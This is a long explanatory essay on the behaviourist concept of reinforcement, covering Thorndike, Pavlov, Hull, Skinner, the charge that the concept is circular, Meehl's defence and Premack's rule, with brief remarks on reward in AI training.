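# Reinforcement and reward: the behaviourist origins of the concept, the charge that it explains nothing, and what this means for AI

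## What did psychologists mean by reinforcement?

In psychology, reinforcement is the process by which an event makes the behaviour it follows more likely in future. If a hungry rat presses a lever, receives a food pellet and from then on presses more often, the food is a reinforcer, and presenting it after the press is reinforcement. The concept was central to behaviourism, a movement that began in the early twentieth century and studied animals and people through their observable behaviour rather than through reports of what they think or feel. It was later adopted in computing. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (here, a program that acts) improves its behaviour by trial and error, using a number called a reward. Companies train chatbots and other AI systems this way.

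Critics have complained for most of a century that the psychological concept of reinforcement explains nothing, or that it is too broad for any observation to count against it. Whether they are right depends partly on which version they are criticizing, because the psychologists who developed the concept meant different things by it.

### Thorndike's cats

Edward Thorndike did the founding experiments as a young researcher at Columbia University and published them in June 1898 as a monograph, *Animal Intelligence*. Most writers on animal minds at the time relied on anecdotes. Thorndike distrusted these because people reported the one dog that found its way home from Brooklyn to Yonkers, but not the hundreds that got lost. He wanted a timed test that he could repeat on many animals.

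Thorndike shut hungry cats, most of them less than a year old, in wooden boxes about 20 inches long, with food outside in view. Each box had its own catch. In box A, a loop of wire hung six inches above the floor, and a string ran from it over a pulley to the bolt on the door, so a cat could get out by clawing the loop, biting it or even rubbing against it in the right way. A cat that got out could eat. If a cat failed in the time allowed, he removed it and gave it nothing.

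At first the cats squeezed at the gaps, bit the bars and clawed at everything within reach, sometimes for eight or ten minutes without a pause, until a paw happened to catch the loop. In *Animal Intelligence* (1911), which reprints the study, Thorndike gives the times for cat 12 in box A. It took 160 seconds to escape on the first trial, then 30, 90 and 60. From the sixteenth trial to the twenty-fourth it never took more than ten. He thought the useless impulses had gradually dropped out while the successful one was "stamped in by the resulting pleasure". *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* (2025) recounts that the decline in escape times persuaded Thorndike that the learning was blind and automatic and involved no sudden insight.

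Box Z is the best evidence for that reading. It had no catch, and Thorndike opened the door himself whenever the cat licked itself or, for other cats, scratched. Licking had no mechanical link to the door, so the cats could not have worked out that it would open it, yet they came to lick themselves as soon as he put them in. Then the lick shrank to a turn of the head and a flick or two of the tongue. If Thorndike kept the door shut after one of these feeble licks, the cat did not try again at once, although it would have done so with a lever. He admitted that he could not explain either the shrinking or the failure to repeat. The lick may have shrunk because a feeble lick that still opened the door would be stamped in as readily as a vigorous one, but that does not explain why the cat failed to repeat it.

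The box experiments also didn't show whether escape or food produced the learning, since the cats got both together. Thorndike noticed that most of the cats paid little attention to the food while they struggled and seemed simply to want to escape. Two others, one old and one sluggish, hardly struggled at all, and he had to let them out and feed them a few times before they would try.

### The law of effect

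The idea that pleasure fixes a successful movement is older than 1898. In his review *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, Postman (1947) traced it to three earlier sources. Associationism, the doctrine of Hobbes, Locke, Hume and many others, treated the mind as a set of connected elements but did little to explain why anyone acts. Hedonism supplied a motive, the pursuit of pleasure and avoidance of pain. Evolutionary theory then made it pressing to explain how an animal selects the useful response from the many it could make. The two older doctrines could be combined to explain this, with pleasure selecting the response and association fixing it.

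The Victorian philosophers Herbert Spencer and Alexander Bain had already combined these ideas. In Spencer's version, animals have evolved by natural selection so that what they find pleasant is mostly good for them. An animal in difficulty moves more or less at random until one movement happens to succeed. Success brings pleasure and a surge of nervous energy towards the organs at work. The surge makes the nervous channels it travels through easier to pass, so next time the energy runs straight down them. Postman pointed out that nobody had any evidence that nervous activity rises with pleasure and falls with pain.

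Thorndike added experiments and, in 1911, a carefully worded law of effect. Under this law, when an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction become, other things being equal, more firmly connected with the situation, so they are more likely to occur when it recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change. Thorndike also proposed a law of exercise, under which repetition alone strengthens a connection, but he later abandoned it or reduced it to a very minor role.

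On this account, the bond between a situation and a response grows stronger. The cat doesn't need to believe that the loop opens the door, or look forward to fish. Short versions of the law tend to leave out the situation. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (2025), for example, describes the law as the principle that people or animals are more likely to repeat actions that lead to rewarding outcomes. That claim is looser than Thorndike's, which gives no reason to expect a cat from box A to claw more often in the kitchen, except to the extent that the kitchen resembles the box.

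Thorndike defined satisfaction by what an animal does, so that it did not have to be a feeling. A satisfying state of affairs is one that the animal "does nothing to avoid" and often acts to attain or preserve, as a hungry animal does with food. An annoying state is one that it commonly avoids and abandons. He refused to equate the satisfying with the useful, since alcohol satisfies people and many healthy things annoy them, and he conceded that nobody can determine an animal's satisfiers with precision "save by observation". He guessed that, underneath, each nerve cell keeps close the connections that favour its own life processes and loosens those that hinder them. This might have given a bodily mark by which to tell a satisfier from an annoyer, but nobody could test it, and Postman classed such proposals as speculation.

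Timing mattered a good deal in the law. Thorndike imagined four boxes in which turning a button opened the door after one, five, fifty or five hundred seconds. A cat would learn the first soonest and almost certainly never learn the last. His critics puzzled for decades over how a consequence can strengthen a response that is already over. He replied that some physiological trace of the connection persists for a short while, and that the satisfaction acts on this trace. Postman thought the dispute was largely a matter of logic, since experimenters can only measure the effect of a consequence on the next occasion.

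Other behaviourists remained suspicious of satisfaction, however carefully it was defined. John B. Watson, the movement's founder, wrote in 1930 that most psychologists believed "kind fairies" formed habits, and he gave Thorndike as his example. Baum (2012) quotes this jibe with some sympathy in *Rethinking Reinforcement*.

### Pavlov's word

Psychologists took the word "reinforcement", along with much of their other vocabulary for learning, from the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov. The word does not appear in Thorndike's law. *Classical Conditioning*, a later survey chapter, lists it with "extinction" and "stimulus generalization" among the terms that came from Pavlov.

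Pavlov studied reflexes by measuring a dog's saliva in drops. *Conditioned Reflexes* (Pavlov, 1927) describes a minor operation that brought the opening of the dog's salivary duct to the outside of its cheek, where he could collect the saliva. Food in the mouth makes any dog salivate. If a metronome starts just before the food arrives, and this happens several times, the dog comes to salivate at the metronome alone. In one demonstration, the saliva started after 9 seconds and reached eleven drops within 45. This works only if the signal comes first. One of Pavlov's colleagues put acid in a dog's mouth and followed it with the smell of vanillin 427 times, and the smell never became a signal. When a different smell came before the acid, 20 pairings were enough to make it one.

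In Pavlov's laboratory, to reinforce a signal meant to follow it with the thing it signalled. In his plainest example, an experimenter injected a dog with apomorphine, a drug that causes vomiting, and sounded a note as it took effect. After he had "reinforced the tone with apomorphine" several times, as Pavlov puts it, the note by itself made the dog restless and set it salivating, with some inclination to vomit. The dog had done nothing to bring about the injection, and no one would expect it to repeat an act that made it sick. In Thorndike's vocabulary, a dose of apomorphine would be an annoyer. Pavlov still called it reinforcement because it strengthened the dog's reflex to the sound.

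When psychologists studying learned action borrowed the word "reinforcement", they kept the suggestion of strengthening but changed nearly everything else about its meaning. According to Schoenfeld (1995), in *"Reinforcement" in behavior theory*, Pavlov had used it simply to describe a relation between two stimuli. In their work it became the central concept, with "new qualifications, new referents, and new expectations", and some theorists began to think of reinforcers as a special class of events whose hidden nature they ought to discover.

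### Hull and Skinner

Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale, was the most ambitious of those who looked for such a nature. He joined Thorndike's law to Pavlov's conditioning in one system, and in *Principles of Behavior* (1943) he made reinforcement depend on the state of the body. A lack of food or water creates a need, the need produces a drive, and a response grows stronger when the need, and so the drive, is reduced soon afterwards. Food reinforces lever pressing in a hungry rat because it reduces hunger. This definition is attractive because an experimenter can create a need by withholding food and predict what will reinforce before the rat has learned anything, so the prediction can turn out to be wrong.

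B. F. Skinner did not want such a theory. He defined a reinforcer as whatever strengthened the response it followed, and the way to identify one was to try it. In 1950, in a passage that Baum quotes, he wrote that the law of effect "is no theory" and only "specifies a procedure for altering the probability of a chosen response". Thorndike's situation is missing here too, because Skinner meant his science of reinforcement to be about behaviour that an animal emits with no trigger that an observer can identify. He called this behaviour "operant", and *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (2026) describes how he separated it from behaviour that a stimulus elicits, such as salivating.

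Suppose that a rat begins to press a lever more often when each press switches on a dim light. Skinner would count the presses and call the light a reinforcer. Hull would have to find a drive that the light reduces, or show that the light had earlier been paired with something that reduces a drive. A follower of Thorndike's 1911 account could check whether the rat, given the chance, approaches the light and stays near it. The three would often agree about food, but for different reasons, so a critic who refutes one of them has not necessarily refuted the others.

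Skinner's apparatus shaped the rest of the vocabulary. Thorndike had to put his cat back in the box after every escape, so he measured how long each escape took. In Skinner's chamber, the rat stays inside and can press the lever at any time while a mechanism delivers pellets and records the presses, so the natural measure is the rate of pressing. An arrangement in which food comes only if the rat presses is called a contingency, because the food depends on what the animal does. If the dispenser dropped a pellet every minute regardless of what the rat did, the rat might well be pressing when one arrived, but there would be no contingency.

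Skinner thought this difference mattered more to the experimenter than to the rat. He argued in 1948 and 1953 that all that matters for the animal is that the reinforcer comes after the response. The animal is always doing something when a reinforcer arrives, so on this view a reinforcer must always strengthen some behaviour. Baum objects that a pizza arriving while someone is watching television does not make that person watch more television. He thinks Skinner was right that making food contingent on pressing increases pressing, but wrong about the reason.

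Reinforcement is supposed to strengthen a response, but nobody observes response strength directly. Psychologists have measured it by escape times, drops of saliva and presses per minute, and these measures need not agree, even for a single animal's behaviour. Nevin and Grace (2000), in *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect*, contrast the rate of a response with its resistance to change, comparing rate to the velocity of a moving body and resistance to its mass. Two responses can be equally strong by rate but differ in resistance to change. For example, two pigeons might peck a key equally fast for grain, but when the experimenter feeds both of them beforehand, one might nearly stop while the other carries on.

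The last term is secondary reinforcement. The dispenser in a lever box clicks as it drops a pellet, and after enough pellets a rat will press for a while to produce the click alone. The click has become a reinforcer through its history with food, much as money has become one for people through what it buys. Hull needed the idea because much of what animals and people learn is not followed by immediate relief of any bodily need. Pavlov had found something close to it among reflexes. His colleague Frolov showed a dog a black square and, fifteen seconds later, sounded a metronome that the dog already associated with food, without giving any food. The square produced no saliva at first, but by the tenth showing it produced five and a half drops. With food reflexes, Pavlov could not get a third signal to work by pairing it with the second. He managed a third with electric shock, but not a fourth.

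If psychologists can recognise a reinforcer only by the strengthening that follows it, calling something a reinforcer may not explain why the behaviour was strengthened. Postman saw this danger of circularity in Thorndike's satisfiers, and the psychologist Paul Meehl tried to answer him in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* (1950). The same problem may arise for the "reward" that engineers use to train AI.

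## Is it circular to say that reinforcers strengthen behaviour?

Suppose we say that a cat in box A learned to claw the loop so quickly because clawing led to fish, and fish satisfies cats. If the only evidence that fish satisfies cats is that they learn to claw loops that lead to fish, the explanation is circular, and mentioning satisfaction adds nothing to the fact that the cat learned.

Postman made the charge of circularity in 1947. He argued that an experimenter can usually discover whether something satisfies an animal only by running a learning experiment, and so cannot then cite the satisfaction as a cause of the learning. He imagined a critic rewording Thorndike's definition as "The animal does what it does because it does it".

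### How far Postman was right

Postman admitted that this parody was probably not entirely fair. Thorndike had defined satisfiers by what an animal seeks or avoids, and one can check for that without teaching the animal anything, for example by putting fish in front of an untrained cat and seeing whether it eats. If the cat ate eagerly but never learned to claw a loop for fish, the law of effect would be wrong. The psychologist Ernest Hilgard defended Thorndike in this way in 1948, in a passage that Meehl quotes. Eight years earlier, however, Hilgard and his co-author Donald Marquis had thought it circular to measure the strength of a reinforcement by the amount of learning it produces and then use that strength to explain the amount.

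Postman had a stronger case about what Thorndike and his colleagues did in the laboratory. In many of their later experiments on people, they said "Right" or "Wrong" after each answer, sometimes adding a small payment or fine. They assumed that "Right" satisfied people and "Wrong" annoyed them, but made no significant attempt to check. Edward Tolman, a psychologist who opposed the law of effect, and his co-workers argued that these words might simply tell people which answer was correct.

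Thorndike's group found that people repeated an answer more often after a meaningless event, such as a click, than after hearing "Wrong". The obvious conclusion is that "Wrong" weakens the tendency to give that answer. But by then Thorndike no longer believed that punishment weakens anything directly, and the group replied that people were free to treat the click as a reward and so might have been rewarding themselves. Postman thought this came "dangerously close to question-begging". I think he was right if nobody could detect the private reward independently of the repetitions, because the group could then have given the same reply about any neutral event.

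Postman also found Thorndike's later account of satisfiers vague. Thorndike explained their action by the "O.K. reaction", an unknown reaction of the nerve cells that a satisfier arouses and that strengthens whatever connections it reaches. This reaction did not depend on pleasure, had little to do with the satisfier's intensity, and could strengthen wrong and useless connections as well as right ones. Postman objected that nobody could measure it, and that Thorndike had described the conditions for it so generally that they covered almost every situation. A psychologist could therefore infer the reaction only after the learning had occurred, which made the explanation circular again.

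Thorndike added other principles, which made more definite predictions. One, "belongingness", was that people learn a connection more easily when its two parts seem to belong together. Another was that vivid stimuli have an advantage in learning. Postman took the need for these additions as a sign that the O.K. reaction could not explain learning on its own.

Postman found the law of effect vague as well as circular, which is a separate fault. Without pleasure or the relief of some tension, he argued, the law can claim only that what follows a response somehow influences later responses, which he called a truism. He thought the law could become an important tool for research if a theorist openly equated satisfaction with the relief of tension and had a way to measure that relief other than by the learning. But he thought the evidence so far supported such a version only over a fairly narrow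 range, mostly in animals.

### Skinner's short answer

Skinner had answered the charge of circularity in two sentences in 1938. He defined a reinforcing stimulus as one with the power to produce the change in behaviour, and wrote that there is "no circularity about this" because only some stimuli turn out to produce the change. On this view, sorting events into reinforcers and non-reinforcers is like sorting powders by whether they dissolve in water. We have to test each powder to find out, but whether it dissolves is still a fact about the powder.

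In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), Skinner described how to test whether an event is a reinforcer. The experimenter records how often a response occurs, makes the event contingent on the response, and sees whether the frequency changes. Skinner thought people can guess correctly what will reinforce others only because they have made a crude survey of what reinforces themselves. The guess works when the other person or animal resembles them.

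He then conceded that it would be circular to go on to say that an event strengthens behaviour "because it is reinforcing". The classification still stands, but calling an event "reinforcing" cannot explain its effect on behaviour, because that effect is the reason for classifying it that way. Likewise, saying that salt dissolves because it is soluble does not explain why it dissolves.

Yet Skinner clearly wanted to use reinforcement to explain some behaviour. A page earlier he had dismissed talk of a patient's "sense of achievement" or "interest" as "explanatory fictions", and had written that someone who readily takes up an activity is showing the effect of reinforcement. This claim about why the person does it needs a defence, which Skinner's two sentences do not supply. Meehl thought the problem deserved longer treatment and tried to provide one.

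### Meehl and the Martian

Meehl distinguished two senses of "circular". A definition is circular if it uses words that themselves depend on the word being defined. Skinner's definition of reinforcement is not circular in this sense, because one can define a stimulus, a response and an increase in strength without mentioning reinforcement. (Meehl conceded that "response" is very hard to define, but for other reasons.) A proof is circular if it assumes what it sets out to prove. Meehl knew of no responsible theorist who had tried to prove the law of effect that way. People on both sides of the debate were running experiments to test the law, which they would hardly have done if they had thought it true by definition.

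He admitted that this leaves an uncomfortable feeling, and explained why. Whenever an animal does anything, something changes, even if only the sensations from its own muscles. If the response then grows stronger, it seems that whatever changed can be called a reinforcer. Learning without reinforcement would then be impossible, and no experiment could show otherwise.

The simplest way to avoid circularity would be to define reinforcers without mentioning learning. Meehl rejected pleasure as a definition because people have motives they are unaware of or cannot put into words, and because rats cannot report pleasure. He also saw little hope of finding a physical property common to everything that rewards an animal. Anyone looking for such a property would first need a list of rewarding things, and would have to identify them without using the property.

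Hull's proposal, drive reduction, was more promising, but nobody could say which bodily events counted as reducing a drive. Even hunger had turned out not to be the same as stomach contractions. Psychologists knew almost nothing about the physiology of some other reinforcers, such as the company of another animal or the switching off of a light. This objection applies more to the physiology of 1950 than to Hull's idea, and better physiology could in principle answer it.

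Meehl therefore went back to defining reinforcers by what they do, but he built the definition up in stages. He imagined a bright Martian, with no experience of needs or satisfactions, watching a rat in a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left and right about equally often. After enough runs it turns right almost every time. The Martian wonders whether something that happens after the turn is responsible, and lists what a right turn brings about that a left turn does not:

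- the rat has twisted its body to the right;
- it is nearer to a wall painted green;
- it is in a wooden box with knots in the wood;
- it is nearer to the North Pole;
- it is nearer to a dynamo on the other side of the campus;
- it is in front of a cup of sunflower seeds.

The Martian varies these one by one with other rats. Changing the wall, the box or the direction of the maze makes no difference within wide limits, and neither does changing the direction of the twist. Without the seeds, no preference develops. On some days a rat that has learned the turn stops favouring it, and on those days it eats few or none of the seeds. The best predictor of this is how long the rat has gone without food. So the Martian can write down a law: a rat that has not eaten recently will turn in a given direction more often if sunflower seeds follow that turn fairly promptly.

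Meehl introduced the term "situational reinforcer" only at this point, for a stimulus that does the strengthening in a law of this kind. He pointed out that nobody can tell from this definition whether any situational reinforcers exist, just as nobody can tell from a definition of "unicorn" whether unicorns exist. It took an experiment to find out that sunflower seeds are one, and the experiment could have shown that they are not.

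### From one maze to every response

The Martian then tries the seeds on behaviour other than right turns in a maze, and finds that hungry rats will also pull chains, press levers, turn wheels, roll marbles and gnaw through paper for them. He generalises from these cases that seeds are a trans-situational reinforcer, meaning that they will strengthen any response a rat can learn.

The qualification "that a rat can learn" covers real exceptions. An animal cannot learn to respond to a difference it cannot perceive, and some sequences are too complicated for its species. Some responses also compete with a stronger one. Meehl gave the example of training a very hungry cat to carry raw liver to a box on the far side of a room and leave it there before getting any food. He thought this almost hopeless, because the cat would eat the liver. But the qualification could easily ruin the argument. If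 psychologists could call a response unlearnable whenever food failed to strengthen it, nothing could count against the claim that food strengthens every learnable response.

Meehl's remedy was to define "learnable" without mentioning reinforcement. A response is learnable if any kind of experience, as opposed to surgery, drugs or growing up, can be shown to strengthen it. An experimenter can then establish that rats can learn to roll marbles before testing whether seeds reinforce marble-rolling.

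Meehl used these terms to state his two laws. According to the Weak Law of Effect, all reinforcers are trans-situational. An event that strengthens one learnable response will also strengthen the others, though perhaps not by the same amount. Refuting this law would require an event that strengthens one response but cannot strengthen another that the species is known to be able to learn. According to the Strong Law of Effect, every learned increase in response strength involves a trans-situational reinforcer. Meehl called this a "rash inductive leap" on the Martian's part. In 1950 he considered the Weak Law less well established than the particular laws about seeds and mazes, and the Strong Law very much in dispute.

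The Weak Law answers Postman. His argument depended on the phrase "a learning experiment", which Meehl noticed is ambiguous. Finding out what reinforces rats does require some learning experiment, but it need not be the one whose result we want to explain. If a psychologist finds on Monday that seeds strengthen lever pressing, and on Tuesday a rat learns to turn right in a maze with seeds at the end, Monday's result is independent evidence that the seeds reinforced the right turn.

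"The rat learned because it was reinforced" then means that the rat learned after an event of a kind known to strengthen responses in its species, and that it would not have learned without that event. Either claim could be false, because there might have been no known reinforcer, or the rat might have learned anyway. Meehl compared this to saying that a patient has certain symptoms because the Koch bacillus, which causes tuberculosis, has invaded the body. That explanation could be wrong even though it doesn't say how the bacillus does its damage.

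Meehl argued that a reinforcer does not have to be tested again with every animal and every response. This makes it useful to know that reinforcers strengthen behaviour, even if the only way to identify one in the first place is to see whether it does so. Wild rats do not eat Purina Chow, a commercial feed, yet any experimenter would expect it to reinforce a new response in a hungry laboratory rat. Meehl thought psychologists could make the same prediction for any non-toxic substance containing sugar, in species from rats to people.

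### The comparison with force

Meehl supported his case with an example from physics. If force means whatever accelerates a mass, then Newton's second law, F = ma, is a definition, and observations may seem irrelevant to it. The Austrian physicist Ernst Mach had faced a similar complaint about his definition of mass, and Meehl modelled his argument on Mach's.

Take two carts, A and B, with a compressed spring between them. When the spring is released, they accelerate in opposite directions. Mach defined the ratio of their masses by the ratio of these accelerations, turned upside down and with the sign changed:

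m_A / m_B = −a_B / a_A

If A accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and B at 1 in the opposite direction, B by definition has twice the mass of A. If magnets replace the spring on the carts, and their own mass is allowed for, the accelerations may be quite different, but their ratio is the same. That is an experimental finding, and without it a physicist could not use masses measured with springs to predict the effect of magnets. Mach could then define force as mass times acceleration. Meehl's argument relies in a similar way on the finding that seeds strengthen lever pressing as well as right turns.

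Meehl also imagined a physicist at a séance who sees glass tumblers rise from the table. By definition some force must be acting on them, but the physicist would still be surprised, because no known kind of force would account for it. The physicist would look for a new kind. Physicists have found new kinds before. Hans Christian Ørsted, for example, found that an electric current deflects a compass needle, which no one could have deduced from Newton's definition of force.

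Psychologists may likewise discover new reinforcers by accident. A colleague, Wilse Webb, had told Meehl about preliminary experiments in which rats responded for the click of an empty food dispenser, although they had never had a chance to associate the click with food. Meehl suggested that almost any change might be reinforcing to an animal that has spent long enough in a monotonous box.

I think the comparison works for the definition of a reinforcer but helps the Strong Law less. A physicist who says only that "some force" lifted the tumblers has not explained anything. To begin to explain it, the physicist must say what produces the force and how it varies, and use this to predict another case. A psychologist who says only that "something must have reinforced" a response has not explained anything either.

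Meehl accepted that calling something a reinforcer can require further evidence. Suppose rats came to turn right more and more often, and no change in the maze made any difference. One might propose that turning right is itself reinforcing. Meehl suggested that an experimenter could test this by blocking the sensations the turn produces to see whether the learning stops, or by producing those sensations artificially to see whether they strengthen another response, such as lifting a paw. He also held that anyone who invokes secondary reinforcement has to show that a particular stimulus followed the response and had earlier occurred together with an established reinforcer.

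### The price of the defence

The defence succeeds by making the law of effect something that experiments can refute, and the Weak Law does face problems. *The Nature of Reinforcement & Its Effects On Acquisition*, a university teaching chapter, covers theories on which an event that reinforces in one situation can fail to do so in another. Meehl did not think exceptions would be particularly serious, because psychologists could list them and look for a pattern. That seems right if there are only a few. If there were many, finding that grain strengthens pecking would no longer give us much reason to expect it to strengthen any other behaviour, and explanations of new cases would be weaker as a result.

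The circularity would not return, though. Even if seeds strengthened only right turns in a T-maze, that would be a fact about rats in general, and a psychologist could use it to give a very narrow explanation of why this particular rat now turns right. The Weak Law makes reinforcement worth invoking in many situations, but a statement about one situation can be informative without it.

Experimenters also have a habit that protects the Weak Law more than it deserves. Meehl observed that when food fails to strengthen a response, psychologists almost never ask whether the food is at fault. They look for a fault in the apparatus or suppose that they have demanded too much of the animal. He cited this as a measure of their confidence in the law. But if they always find something else to blame, and never establish separately that the animal could have learned the response, their confidence is no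 evidence that the law is true.

The Strong Law is even harder to test. In the experiments on "latent learning" that H. C. Blodgett began in the 1920s, rats explored a maze with no food at the end, then made far fewer errors soon after food appeared there. They seemed to have learned the layout before anyone rewarded them. Meehl pointed out that even this result is compatible with the Strong Law as he had worded it, because the big drop in errors came after a reinforcement. A follower of Hull could add that some slight reinforcement during the early exploration had made the later learning faster. Meehl admitted that it would be difficult to design an experiment to refute the law as long as it did not specify amounts and times. The accusation that reinforcement can accommodate any result is a serious one here, but the problem is this missing detail rather than the definition of a reinforcer.

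### Does reinforcement explain or only describe?

Many of Skinner's followers chose a safer course than Meehl's and gave up the claim that the word "reinforcement" explains anything. Epstein (1978), drawing on the behaviour analyst Charles Catania, wrote in *Reinforcement, explanation, and B. F. Skinner* that reinforcement is "simply a name we give to certain facts". On this view, there is no reinforcement hypothesis to refute. It also does not count against the concept if animals sometimes learn without obvious reinforcement, since the word names one relation between behaviour and the environment and was never meant to cover all behaviour.

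The last point is fair, since only someone who holds the Strong Law has to worry about learning without reinforcement. But by Epstein's own definition, calling a stimulus a reinforcer is a causal claim that may be mistaken, and not just a label for what the experimenter sees. He calls a stimulus a reinforcer if a response increases "because (and only because)" the stimulus follows it. Suppose a rat presses a lever more often once each press turns on a light. The light may simply have made the rat more active in general. To rule this out, the experimenter has to show that the same number of flashes, delivered regardless of what the rat does, would not have the same effect. Baum evidently also thinks the concept of reinforcement makes claims that can be false, since he calls it "almost certainly incorrect".

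Part of the confusion arises because "reinforcement" can mean the presentation of food, the process by which food changes behaviour, or the change itself. In *Behavior, Process, and Evolution in the Multiscale Molar Paradigm*, for instance, it is the conventional name for the increase and maintenance of the activity that produces the food. In that sense, "pressing increased because of reinforcement" means that pressing increased because it increased. If the word refers to the delivery of pellets after presses, the same sentence gives a cause.

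François Tonneau, a behaviour theorist, cleared up much of this in 2008 when he argued that one cannot explain a phenomenon by describing it, but can explain it by describing a different phenomenon (quoted in Peperkamp, 2017, *December 30, 2015*). Suppose a rat presses a lever quickly this morning. A record of this morning's presses only describes that behaviour, but a record showing that presses produced pellets all last week helps to explain it. The second record is also a description of what happened last week, so we don't need to decide whether reinforcement is "really" a description or an explanation.

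Paniagua (1985), in *The Relational Definition of Reinforcement*, argued that the definition itself is circular, because it defines one thing by its relation to another and all such definitions are tautologies. He thought this was harmless and no different from what happens in physics, genetics or economics. His disagreement with Meehl seems to me mostly verbal. "Parent" is a relational word too. It is empty to say that parents have children, but if I say that the woman next door is a parent, I could be wrong. In the same way, it is empty to say that reinforcers strengthen behaviour, but the claim that sunflower seeds do could be false.

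A more serious version of the charge concerns the strength that reinforcers are supposed to increase. De Haan and Simon (2024), in *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment*, accept "response strength" as another term for the probability of a response, but they object when psychologists treat it as a hidden property that shows in the rate, speed and persistence of behaviour. It is then circular to say that a rat presses faster because the response has grown stronger, since the faster pressing is the only sign that it has.

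Peter Killeen and his colleague Hall tried to measure this hidden quantity with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding what several measures have in common. They concluded that their measures of responding reflected a single underlying strength. But in their model the overall rate of response matched that strength perfectly, with a loading of 1.0. As de Haan and Simon point out, this makes it doubtful that the model needs strength at all, since the response rate already carries the same information. Meehl's argument does not solve this problem. He showed how to identify a reinforcer by experiments other than the one to be explained, but he assumed that psychologists could tell when a response had become stronger. They can if "stronger" means more frequent, but then strength does not cause the frequency.

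Circular definition, then, is the weakest of the charges against reinforcement. The charge that survives applies to particular explanations, when someone infers the reinforcer from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Thorndike's group did this with the click. The mistake is even more tempting outside the laboratory, where nobody controls what follows a person's actions, and the linguist Noam Chomsky later made this charge a central part of his attack on Skinner's account of language. Skinner himself gave an example of how to avoid the mistake. If someone keeps seeing a friend, saying that the friendship must be reinforcing proves little. One has to check whether the visits become less frequent when the friend stops supplying the supposed reinforcer, and more frequent when the friend supplies it again.

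That still means waiting to see whether the behaviour changes. Meehl thought it "an essentially irrational demand" to want to know what will reinforce a species before studying it at all. But a species can be studied without testing each possible reinforcer, and some later psychologists looked for something they could measure beforehand that would predict what would reinforce behaviour.

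## Can a reinforcer be identified before it is tried?

A rule that identified reinforcers from facts gathered before any learning would answer Postman more completely than Meehl's defence did. With such a rule, a psychologist could watch an untrained rat, predict what would reinforce what, and then test the prediction.

### Sweetness without food

Hull's drive reduction was already a rule of this kind. The obvious test was to look for something animals would work for even though it met no bodily need. Saccharin seemed ideal because it tastes sweet but has no food value and passes through the body chemically unchanged. Rats prefer it to plain water, and Sheffield and Roby reported in 1950 that it also served as a reward in learning experiments.

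A follower of Hull could answer that sweetness is only a secondary reinforcer, which gets its power from having been paired with sugar. Valenstein and Weber collected the evidence against this reply in *Potentiation of Insulin Coma by Saccharin*. Rats keep preferring saccharin through repeated tests, although it never nourishes them. Very young rats even prefer it to a solution of lactose, the sugar in rat milk, although they have had the most chance to associate lactose with being fed.

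But Valenstein and Weber doubted that a substance with no food value must have no effect on the body. They injected rats with enough insulin to kill about half of them and gave them saccharin, water or glucose to drink. Glucose protected the rats. Over nine tests, significantly more rats died after drinking saccharin than after drinking water, so saccharin had evidently affected their bodies. Valenstein and Weber suggested that it might release more insulin or slow the breakdown of insulin. This hardly helps Hull, since extra insulin lowers blood sugar, which is closer to hunger than to relief from it. They also called any connection with saccharin's power as a reward speculative. Still, their result shows how hard it would be to prove that a reinforcer meets no need, as long as any change in the body might count as meeting one.

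Later experiments found that nourishment does matter. Beeler, McCutcheon and colleagues (2012) reported in *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food* that taste alone was enough to make animals prefer a solution and drink more of it. But a solution without nutrition was a much weaker reinforcer, and animals did not increase their responding for it over time, as they did for sucrose.

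Yet nutrients can reinforce without hunger. *Ingestive Classics*, from the Society for the Study of Ingestive Behavior, describes rats that always had as much complete food as they wanted. Whenever they drank a solution of one flavour, a tube delivered carbohydrate to their stomachs. They came to choose that flavour 96% of the time, and the preference lasted through days of tests without the carbohydrate. One could say that even a well-fed rat has some need for energy, but then the experimenter can no longer predict from hours without food when food will reinforce.

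Other reinforcers have no obvious connection with need. Rats press a bar to turn on a light or to run in a wheel, and monkeys work for something to look at. Hull's followers could have proposed a drive for each of these reinforcers, and deprivation does seem to affect how well they work. One monkey had the same lever to play with in 252 half-hour sessions, separated by gaps of about 15, 39 or 65 hours. It pressed the lever 4,109 times, most often after the longest gaps. But if the pressing is the only evidence of a drive to press levers, the drive doesn't explain the pressing.

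### Premack's rule

The psychologist David Premack, who described the monkey, suggested that drives were unnecessary. In his view, hunger makes food reinforcing because it makes eating more likely, and anything else that made an activity likely would work as well. *Toward Empirical Behavior Laws* (Premack, 1959) states the rule that one activity will reinforce another if, and only if, the animal does the first at a higher rate when it is free to do either. An experimenter measures both rates before making either activity depend on the other. Postman's objection does not arise, because this requires no learning experiment.

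The rule also treats reinforcers as activities. Eating reinforces a rat's lever pressing, and the pellet matters because the rat eats it. Killeen (2014), in *Pavlov + Skinner = Premack*, called this a stroke of genius and observed that people work mostly for the chance to spend time and energy on things they enjoy, such as cooking or playing golf.

If Premack was right, whether an activity is a reinforcer depends on what it is supposed to reinforce. If an animal does A most often, B less often and C least, B should reinforce C but not A. He thought psychologists had missed this because they nearly always tested hungry rats with food, and a hungry rat eats more often than it does anything else the experimenter is likely to ask of it.

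Premack tried the rule on only one animal, a capuchin monkey, using a lever and a small hinged door. When it had just one of them for 90 minutes, the monkey pressed the lever about 50 times or used the door about 100 times. When the door would open only after a lever press, the monkey pressed about 120 times a session. When the lever would work only after the monkey had used the door, its use of the door did not increase. Premack admitted that the second result was weak evidence, because the monkey had seldom pressed the lever soon after using the door, so the lever had little chance to reinforce door use.

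Premack's better-known experiment used a whole class of 33 first-graders with an average age of 6.7 years. Each child spent 15 minutes with a pinball machine and a dispenser that supplied another piece of chocolate whenever the child ate the last one. Twenty played more often than they ate, and Premack called them manipulators. He called the other 13 eaters, including three who had played and eaten equally often. Three or four days later, he required half of each group to eat a chocolate before each play, and the other half to play before each chocolate.

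The manipulators who had to eat in order to play ate a median of 19 more chocolates than before, compared with 4 more for the manipulators who could eat only after playing. The eaters who had to play in order to eat made about nine more plays on average, compared with two more for the other eaters. So chocolate reinforced playing pinball for the eaters, while pinball reinforced eating for the manipulators, even though psychologists had usually treated eating as a reinforcer of other behaviour.

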